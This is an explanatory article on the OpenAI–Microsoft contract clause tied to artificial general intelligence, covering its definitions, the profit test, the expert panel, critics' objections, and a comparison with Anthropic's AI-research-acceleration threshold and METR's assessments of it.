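# Criticism of the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause as a commercial redefinition of AGI

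## What the contract said about AGI, from 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contract between OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of ability of a human. Under the clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause lasted from July 2019 to April 2026, during which the two companies changed what counted as AGI, who decided whether it had been achieved, and how much Microsoft stood to lose. They added a test based on profit in 2023 and a panel of independent experts in October 2025. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that these terms turned a question about what machines can do into something two companies could negotiate.

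### The Charter definition and the 2019 contract

OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, published a short statement of its principles, called the Charter, in April 2018. The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced that wording back, unchanged, to at least March 2019. The Charter definition already mentions economic value, but only to identify which tasks matter. A system meets the definition if it does that work well enough, whether or not it earns anyone money.

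OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 it placed a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Microsoft put in $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to court files that GeekWire examined. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) reported the deal on July 22, 2019, the day the companies announced it.

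OpenAI explained its reasoning in a post the same day, which Willison quotes. It said that selling a product was the obvious way to cover costs but would have changed the lab's focus, so it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft commercialize them. Microsoft could sell what came before AGI, while AGI itself stayed outside commercial licences, where the nonprofit's mission could govern it. OpenAI later stated on its website that the commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Elon Musk's lawyers cited those words in their August 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter* reproduces.

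For almost seven years outsiders knew the contract only through such descriptions. Its text came out in early May 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the nonprofit mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, an item in Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the trial for The Verge, describes a 36-page agreement that defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Read literally, the contract is a little stricter, since one system has to do most of the work and a collection of specialized ones would not qualify, but there is no sign that either company ever relied on the difference.

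Because the definition was so loose, much depended on who applied it. OpenAI's board had sole authority to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The dispute over GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how much discretion the board had. Microsoft's own scientists wrote that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. Musk's complaint went further and alleged that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, but the board did not declare it.

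Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost after a declaration of AGI. TechRepublic and GeekWire say it would have lost access to future models, and TechRepublic adds that it could have kept using existing ones. Willison says more broadly that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have been void. The narrower version fits the clause's stated purpose better, because models licensed before AGI would still be pre-AGI technology.

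### Sufficient AGI and the origin of the $100 billion

In 2023, the year Microsoft committed a further $10 billion, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". The public learned of it in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. By that account, which Willison reproduces, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents.

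The profit threshold came from OpenAI's capped-profit structure and was not chosen as a measure of intelligence. The structure capped each investor's return at a "target redemption amount". OpenAI would pay investors out of its profits until all of them had reached their caps, and anything left would go to the nonprofit. The University of Michigan invested $20 million against a target of $2 billion, a hundredfold return, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. Microsoft invested about $13 billion against a target of $92 billion, roughly seven times its money. The $92 billion figure appears in planning documents from early 2023 described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), and in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next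 IBM* attributes to the company's president, Brad Smith. In 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining", noting in an email that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies.

The $100 billion in the test is the total of the early investors' profit caps, but it is less clear which caps were counted. If Microsoft's $92 billion cap is included in full, only about $8 billion is left for everyone else. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the court that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion under the 2023 agreement to pay off all holders. If both the $100 billion and $275 billion figures are right, "earliest investors" covered only part of the claims on OpenAI's profits.

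The ceilings were also set to rise. Microsoft's target was to increase with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four 20 percent increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion, before inflation. The wording reported by The Information ties AGI to the total that investors are *entitled* to, which was $100 billion at the time. If the contract followed that wording, the bar for AGI would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to AI. But the contract may have fixed the number instead, and the reports don't settle which.

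The $100 billion in the test is commonly misread as annual profit. It was a total that OpenAI could accumulate over however many years it needed, because the ceilings it came from were lifetime totals. OpenAI also did not have to have earned the money. In The Information's phrase, the systems must "have the ability to generate" the profits, so a company could in principle meet the test while still losing money, on the day it finished a sufficiently capable system. Somebody would then have to forecast what the system could earn, which would mean judging markets, prices and competitors as much as the machine. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* makes the common mistake of treating the profits as money OpenAI had to have earned. It notes that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, and concludes that the threshold could be many years off.

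The arrangement makes some sense from an investor's point of view. Under the 2019 terms, the board could have declared AGI before Microsoft had made its money back, and Microsoft would have lost access to the future models that were supposed to produce its returns. With the profit test, Microsoft would lose access only once the technology could earn enough to pay it in full. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined such an ending, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, hands investors "a check for their capped return" and says goodbye.

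### How the two tests combined

That explanation assumes that the profit test limited the board's power to declare AGI, which is disputed. Two articles that the magazine WIRED published in 2025 describe the contract differently. In one, Microsoft lost access only if the board declared AGI under the Charter definition and the profit test for "sufficient AGI" was also met. In the other, the board's declaration alone was enough to cut Microsoft off from AGI at once, and the board could make it at any time.

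The published contract can't be used to decide between them, because it dates from 2019, four years before the companies wrote the profit test. It shows only that the Charter definition was once the sole definition.

The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it favors the first account. The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems had the required ability, which makes the profit test a necessary condition. The Decoder summarizes the same report as the Charter definition with a profit requirement added, and mentions a source who said that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. Luciano-Adams reported that at the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. Both the access through 2030 and the 2023 change are hard to reconcile with a clause under which a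 declaration by the board was enough to end access immediately.

GeekWire, however, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, wrote that before October 2025 a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, and mentioned no second condition. TechRepublic joined the two tests with "or", so that either a declaration or the profit threshold would have put Microsoft's access at risk. These are passing summaries in articles about other matters, and Molo was an advocate making a case. It seems more likely that both tests had to be met, but confirming this would require the text of the 2023 agreement.

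### The expert panel of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's capped return became an ordinary shareholding of about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. The conversion ended the capped returns from which the profit threshold had been calculated.

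*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) set out new contract terms under which OpenAI's board no longer had the final decision on whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel had to verify it. Nothing in the announced terms let the panel declare AGI on its own initiative. OpenAI did not announce who would sit on the panel or how it would decide, and critics soon complained about both.

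A declaration also came to matter less. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed the principle of 2019, since AGI was no longer outside the commercial licence. Three things still depended on AGI:

- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's licence stayed exclusive until AGI, and so did the right of Azure, its cloud service, to be the only host of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models.
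- **Research methods.** Microsoft kept access to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The category was narrow. Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models all fell outside it, and Microsoft retained its rights to those.
- **The revenue share.** OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a portion of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period. Bloomberg's sources put the portion at 20 percent, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI finally finalize their terms of divorce*.

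The old contract had barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. Under the new one, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models were subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

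The announcement did not include the definition. Four months later, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft sought to prevent speculation about their own deal. The *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* of February 27, 2026, said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), but it did not include the definition either. Readers of the two announcements could not tell whether the panel would have to apply the Charter definition, the profit test or some combination of the two.

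### April 2026 and the end of the clause

Two months after that assurance, the question stopped mattering to the contract. Under the terms of April 27, 2026, which OpenAI (2026) published as *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives the percentage as 20 and the cap as $38 billion, which would be Microsoft's share of $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

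The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from its phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone, but qualifies this with "as far as I can tell". Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, states more definitely that there is no longer a panel or any term that depends on a declaration, and that OpenAI may never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The inference is strong, since the new terms set fixed dates or drop exclusivity where the October terms depended on AGI. Only the access to research methods remains unclear, because the April announcement does not address it.

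A July 2026 report of another revision almost certainly describes the April deal. On July 28, Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but he cites no new agreement or date. The terms he lists are those of April: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, freedom to use other clouds, products launching first on Azure, no more payments from Microsoft, and capped payments to Microsoft through 2030. Ten days later, 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai about Microsoft's income from OpenAI, reviewed the changes in the relationship and named April as the latest update to the contract.

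## The case against a profit threshold

### Marcus and the iPhone

Soon after The Information reported the $100 billion test, Gary Marcus attacked it in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*. He probably wrote the essay in early January 2025, since he looks ahead to that year and complains about a new blog post by Altman. That post is most likely "Reflections", which the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates to January 5.

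Marcus argues that AGI has long had a reasonably clear meaning and that people keep trying to change it. In May 2023 he defined it as intelligence that is general and flexible, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He had discussed this definition with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, and both approved. He and his colleague Ernie Davis also proposed concrete tests, none of which involves money, such as watching a film and explaining the characters' motives, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, or converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that can be checked symbolically.

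Marcus then accuses OpenAI of two "economic redefinitions", one of which is the Charter definition. He points out that a company could replace each job with a separate specialized system, and none of those systems would be general. That is a fair complaint about the Charter, which uses the plural "systems", but not about the contract with Microsoft, which required a single system. Calling the Charter a redefinition is also odd, since OpenAI published it five years before Marcus wrote his own definition. Usefulness at work was part of the idea even earlier. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition under which AI had to rival the human brain and also be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

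Marcus has a better case against the other redefinition, the test of $100 billion in profit. He says that it drops any reference to cognition, and adds, "By that absurd definition, Apple iPhones achieved AGI long ago." Since iPhones aren't AGI, profit can't be enough. A defender could answer that the contract covered only systems built by OpenAI, but whether a machine is intelligent can't depend on who built it.

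The iPhone example is weaker if a system had to meet both the Charter definition and the profit test, which is the more likely reading of the 2023 terms. An iPhone fails the Charter definition because it isn't highly autonomous and doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under that reading, the profit test can only exclude systems that are capable enough to count as AGI. Critics of the contract therefore need the opposite example, a system that meets the Charter definition but can't make $100 billion.

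The technology journalist Paul Thurrott had raised a different objection in late December 2024, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. He treats AGI as a technical term and thinks people can prove or disprove that a system qualifies by using it. In his view, the companies were "pretending to tie their partnership to AGI" when they could have tied it openly to profits. He assumed that the $100 billion meant annual profit and, given OpenAI's losses, expected the partnership to last "basically forever". He misread the figure, but his objection to calling a profit threshold AGI doesn't depend on it.

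### The threshold as a repayment condition

The best reply to both critics is that the $100 billion was a condition for repaying early investors, not a claim about what intelligence is. The way OpenAI set its profit caps supports this. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects public statements and press reports, explains that the cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". The total from such deals therefore depends on who invested, when, and how well they bargained.

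Estimates of AGI's economic value also suggest that nobody chose the profit threshold as a sign of AGI's arrival. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely on work by the economist Anton Korinek, who put the possible worldwide value of AGI at between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion. Even the lower estimate is more than ten thousand times the threshold, a gap that the difference between worldwide value and one company's profit hardly explains.

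A year before the public knew of the profit threshold, Matt Levine imagined OpenAI repaying its investors. In his hypothetical, which Willison (2023) quoted on November 20, the investors protest but have no legal recourse because they agreed to the terms. The payment settles what OpenAI owes them, and nobody uses its size to judge whether the machine is intelligent.

The need to repay investors explains the number but not why the companies called the condition AGI. Parties to a contract can define a word however they like, and "sufficient AGI" at least has a qualifier, which suggests that the drafters knew they were describing something other than AGI in general. But OpenAI was using the same word in public when it promised that its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. A reader would naturally take this to mean that a machine with human breadth of ability would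 fall outside the licence. If both tests had to be met, then after 2023 such a machine would fall outside the licence only once it could earn enough to pay the investors off. That is a much weaker commitment, and the public did not learn of the change until December 2024. Thurrott's alternative, a clause that openly ended Microsoft's access once the technology could repay the company, would have avoided the problem. It would have protected Microsoft just as well, and outsiders could have seen what the promise was worth.

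### Tests of ability

METR lists the $100 billion figure among definitions based on economic effects, alongside one that equates AGI with 10 percent growth in world GDP, and separates both from definitions based on capability. METR's own working definition shows that a test can refer to work without referring to earnings. Under that definition, AI is AGI if it automates nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months.

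In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an early graded scale in a paper called *Levels of AGI*. The scale separates how well a system does a task from how many kinds of task it can do. In METR's summary, the five levels run from "Emerging" (matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (outperforming every skilled person), and ChatGPT and Gemini are rated Emerging AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead reports that Morris and colleagues rated current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and short of any level of AGI. METR is probably right, because "narrow" is a strange word for a chatbot that will attempt almost any written task. Either way, the ratings are now of historical interest.

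A more recent proposal produces a score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-wrote, defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The abilities include mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10 percent of the total and is divided into parts with their own points. Mathematics, for example, is divided into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2 percent each. Anyone can give a system the tasks and judge the results by hand, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

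GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Unlike a profit figure, the method identifies which abilities a model lacks, though later models need their own scores.

The score also depends on human choices. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favor breadth, but another team could defend different weights. A system with no long-term memory storage could still reach 90 percent. But the tasks and weights are public, so a critic can say exactly which one is wrong. A system's score, unlike its profit, also doesn't fall when a competitor cuts its prices.

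A pure test of ability would not have suited Microsoft, however. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. A machine could score 100 percent while specialists were still better at most paid work, and before investors had received any money. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to use a different measure, but they did not have to call it AGI.

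### Thresholds based on risk

Developers also set thresholds for abilities that could be dangerous, whether or not the system counts as AGI. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research. It worries that as AI takes over more of the research, people may lose track of parts of the process and struggle to control them.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet this threshold under Anthropic's safety policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the baseline rate at which the company's models improve. The doubling counts only if automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend looks likely to produce further acceleration.

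On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

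METR had just finished examining the same question using internal data. Over 11 weeks, its researchers reviewed performance figures for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

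Even with a numerical threshold and this much data, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 already had, although it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic appeared to be past the threshold already.

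Risk-based thresholds share some of the faults that critics found in the AGI clause. Anthropic wrote the rule, judged for itself whether it had met it, and relied on forecasts that it has not published in full. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The phrase "observe or expect" a doubling in Anthropic's policy resembles "ability to generate" in the Microsoft contract, because both allow a decision before the results are in. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

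Anthropic's threshold requires it to estimate how fast AI will improve, which bears directly on the danger it is trying to manage, whereas the profit test would have required an estimate of sales and prices. Once it meets its threshold, Anthropic plans to take steps that do not end a licence or stop a sale: recording critical development activity, searching for security threats from people and AI systems, and carrying out systematic alignment assessments, which check whether its models behave as intended.

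### Three invented systems

Three imaginary systems show where the tests give different answers. The narrow product only designs drugs and has earned its maker $100 billion. The general system outperforms people at most paid work and has every ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but several rivals sell equally good systems, and competition has pushed prices down almost to cost. The research system is never sold and does little besides AI research, but it has doubled the pace at which its maker's models improve, and further acceleration is likely.

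| Test | Narrow product | General system | Research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's 2023 definition | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| Charter definition | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI |
| Sufficient AGI alone | Met | Disputable | Disputable |
| Charter definition and sufficient AGI together | Not AGI | Disputable | Not AGI |
| *Levels of AGI* | Narrow | General, above Emerging | Narrow |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Far below 100% | 100% | Far below 100% |
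| Anthropic's research threshold | Not met | Probably met | Met |

The narrow product, like the iPhone, qualifies as AGI only if profit is the sole test. Critics of the contract need the example of the general system. It qualifies as AGI under every test of ability, but its status under the contract depends on what "able to generate" means.

If the general system made $500 million a year at current prices, it would need 200 years to make $100 billion. It would need only four years if it had the market to itself and made $25 billion a year. The wording that The Information reported doesn't specify which market to assume, and it sets no deadline. Without a deadline, almost any profitable system could eventually generate $100 billion. With a short deadline and current prices, the general system would fail the test, but it could qualify as AGI if its rivals went bankrupt, even if the system itself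 hadn't changed. The two sides could therefore have disagreed in good faith about whether a system passed, because the answer would have depended on assumptions about competition.

It is hard to decide which profits to count for the research system. It has earned nothing, but the models it helps to build may sell for far more than they otherwise would. Those profits could be credited to the research system, to the products, or to both together, since the reported wording refers to "systems" in the plural. If the Charter definition also applies, how the profits are credited makes no difference, because a system that does only AI research doesn't outperform humans at most work.

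### Dangerous systems that earn too little

The profit threshold also creates a safety problem. In 2019 OpenAI kept AGI out of commercial licences so that the nonprofit's mission could govern it. Once the profit test became a further condition, Microsoft would keep its licence to a system that was general and dangerous but unprofitable, such as the general system in the table. Low prices could keep that system from counting as AGI without making it any safer, and might put it in more hands.

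This objection follows from the reported terms and differs from the one Mowshowitz and Lovely made, which was about money. The "theft" in Mowshowitz's title is the loss of the profit cap, above which OpenAI's profits would have gone to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz cites Levine's estimate that the old cap reached only about $272 billion, close to the $275 billion that David Schizer gave at the Musk trial. The similarity of these figures makes it more likely that the $100 billion in the AGI test covered only some of the investors' claims, but it doesn't help determine whether a dangerous system would have stayed under licence.

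Dropping the profit test would have solved only part of the problem. The research system has the ability that Anthropic's threshold is meant to identify, and Cotra calls METR's findings on that kind of acceleration the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Yet the research system would have stayed under licence even if the Charter definition had been the only test. Any contract that relies on the term AGI alone will miss systems that are dangerous without being general. Removing a system from Microsoft's licence would not have made it safe either, since OpenAI could still have deployed it.

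The objection is strongest for the period between 2023 and October 2025, and only if declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to the system. Musk's lawyer said at trial that the 2023 agreement had already extended that access to AGI. From October 2025, Microsoft's licence clearly covered models made after AGI, so a dangerous system would have stayed under licence whether or not it passed the test.

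## The case against the expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft explained in some detail what would happen once the expert panel verified a declaration of AGI, but said almost nothing about how the panel would decide.

### From declaration to verdict

OpenAI had to declare AGI before the panel could act. It did not announce what counted as a declaration, what evidence it would have to submit, or who inside the company could make the declaration, a power that had belonged to its board. In February 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. There is no sign that either company treated the first remark as a declaration under the contract,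 but nothing in the published terms showed why it wasn't one.

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the companies did not disclose the panel's members or how they would select them. The best clue comes from a joint interview that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave two days after the announcement. The interviewer, the investor Brad Gerstner, said he understood that the two companies would jointly pick a kind of jury, which would rule fairly quickly. Neither man corrects him in the transcript reproduced in *Satya Nadella and Sam Altman Jointly Address Key Issues* (Sharma). Altman replied that AGI needed a formal process because the technology would take unexpected turns, and Nadella agreed. Their silence on this point is weak evidence, but Altman had corrected Gerstner about another part of the deal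 earlier in the conversation, so he probably would have objected if the description had been badly wrong.

The companies published no criteria for the panel. Outsiders did not know whether members could test unreleased models themselves or would have to rely on OpenAI's results, whether they had to agree unanimously, or whether they would publish their reasons. The announcement mentions no appeal. But the two companies could have overruled the panel, since the parties to a contract can change it whenever both agree. In April 2026 they amended the contract to remove the panel.

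OpenAI described the last step, the change in rights and payments, most fully, but its wording is inconsistent. Verification by the panel would end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to research methods. The compute thresholds on models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's intellectual property applied "prior to AGI being declared", which suggests that OpenAI's declaration alone would lift them. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, with no mention of declaration or verification. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had confirmed it in June, the public terms would not have shown whether Microsoft still had exclusivity in March.

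Reporters read some of these terms in incompatible ways. Edwards wrote that Microsoft would lose its rights to model weights and architecture once the panel confirmed AGI, or in 2030 at the latest, whereas OpenAI wrote that Microsoft keeps them. Edwards also read the compute thresholds as a minimum that Microsoft's models had to exceed, while Hayden Field of The Verge read them as a limit.

No public record shows that the companies named a member or that the panel met. They may have chosen members privately, but OpenAI is not known to have made a formal declaration, so the panel would have had nothing to verify.

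### The Decoder's two objections

A week after the announcement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were "the ones making the call", with no public standards or independent oversight. Another Decoder article, *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, argued that a scientific milestone had become a bargaining chip, a label the companies could apply or withdraw when it suited them.

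Interested companies write every commercial contract, so their role in writing this one proves little by itself. It matters more that their interests conflicted. Field (2025) points out in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to slow it down. If the two chose the panel jointly, neither could easily have filled it with allies.

The panel also improved on the earlier arrangement. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) counts the panel as a win for Microsoft because the company reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one high-performing model. Even if the profit test had already limited OpenAI's power to declare AGI, the panel added a second obstacle. The Decoder goes too far in saying that the companies would decide, at least if the panel's members were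 as independent as the announcement promised.

But the conflict of interest between OpenAI and Microsoft protects only those two companies. Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel could have done nothing if both companies had preferred not to raise the question of AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* overlooks this when it tells consumers to find the deal reassuring because there would be at least some outside checks on OpenAI as its models get stronger. The panel would have checked a single claim, at a time of OpenAI's choosing, and had no announced role in monitoring models that OpenAI did not call AGI.

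The Decoder also objects that the companies staked billions on a term their own leaders dismissed. As evidence that Nadella did so, it cites a February 2025 podcast. In the transcript published by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella says, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." Benchmark hacking means getting a good score without the achievement the score is supposed to measure. Nadella said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10 percent.

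Nadella complained about "AGI hype" in the same answer, but he mainly criticized companies that declare their own AI to be AGI. Requiring outside experts to confirm the claim is a reasonable response to that worry, so the quotation supports The Decoder's case less than it first appears to.

The evidence against Altman is stronger. In August 2025 CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, and he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term". *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) summarized his view as being that rapid advances were making AGI harder to define. On the day of the October deal, Altman called the term "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 than to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". Field replied that OpenAI would have to satisfy at least Microsoft.

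After the deal, Altman said of AGI that "we never defined that" and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central. But OpenAI had defined AGI in its Charter and again in the 2019 contract.

Still, thinking a term is bad while keeping it in a contract that already depends on it isn't hypocritical, since both parties must agree to remove it. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. The October terms look like a compromise that kept the clause but made less depend on it. The Decoder accuses the companies in its headline of making AGI the linchpin of their deals, but AGI had been a linchpin since 2019. Altman's remarks do show that he knew people disagreed about the meaning of AGI. That was a good reason to spell out what the panel would look for, but the companies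 published no such criteria.

The Decoder also cites OpenAI's March 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, when its systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. It now regarded the arrival of AGI as "just one point along a series of systems", each more useful than the last. OpenAI was writing about safety, and argued that if progress is gradual, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing and studying the current one.

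A contract can treat AGI as a binary switch even if AI develops gradually, although The Decoder sees a contradiction between the two. The law changes people's rights at 18, even though they mature gradually, and this works because everyone can tell where the line is. But if AI improves in small steps, successive models will differ very little, and a panel without a precise standard could defend drawing the line at any of several of them.

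### How contracts use neutral experts

Businesses commonly send technical questions to an outside specialist, a practice lawyers call expert determination. For example, the price of a company may depend on its profit in the year after the sale, and the buyer and seller may calculate that profit differently. Their contract may have an independent accountant decide. If so, it defines the question and either names the accountant or explains how to find one, often by letting a professional body choose if the two sides can't agree. Each side submits its figures and arguments. The accountant can draw on professional knowledge and usually decides without anything like a trial, and both sides have already promised to accept the answer.

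Courts seldom reopen an expert's decision. English courts, for instance, will generally enforce a mistaken answer to the question in the contract, but not an answer to a different question. This makes the process quick and cheap, and the wording of the question very important.

The accountant also needs agreed accounting rules. Without them, two honest accountants could report different profits from the same books because one counted a sale when the customer ordered and the other when the customer paid. The losing side could not point to an error in either report.

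The AGI panel broadly resembles expert determination, and to that extent Field was right that outside review made sense. But Field also thought the experts should help define AGI, whereas OpenAI announced only that they would verify a declaration of it, which means applying a definition someone has already written. A panel that wrote its own definition would be setting a central term of the deal after both companies had signed it. Companies sometimes accept this, as when they let an expert set a "fair" price, but it gives the members far more power and makes their selection matter more. Edwards makes a similar leap, from not knowing who would sit on the panel to not knowing what criteria it would use. Knowing the members would reveal the criteria only if the members were free to choose them.

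### Partial judges and missing standards

Critics of the panel often conflate the complaint that its members might favor one side with the complaint that they had no public standard to apply. The companies could have addressed the first complaint in familiar ways, by each appointing one member, letting those two choose a third, and excluding anyone with a financial interest in the outcome. Finding experts without such an interest might have been difficult in practice, since many leading AI researchers have worked for a lab or hold shares in one.

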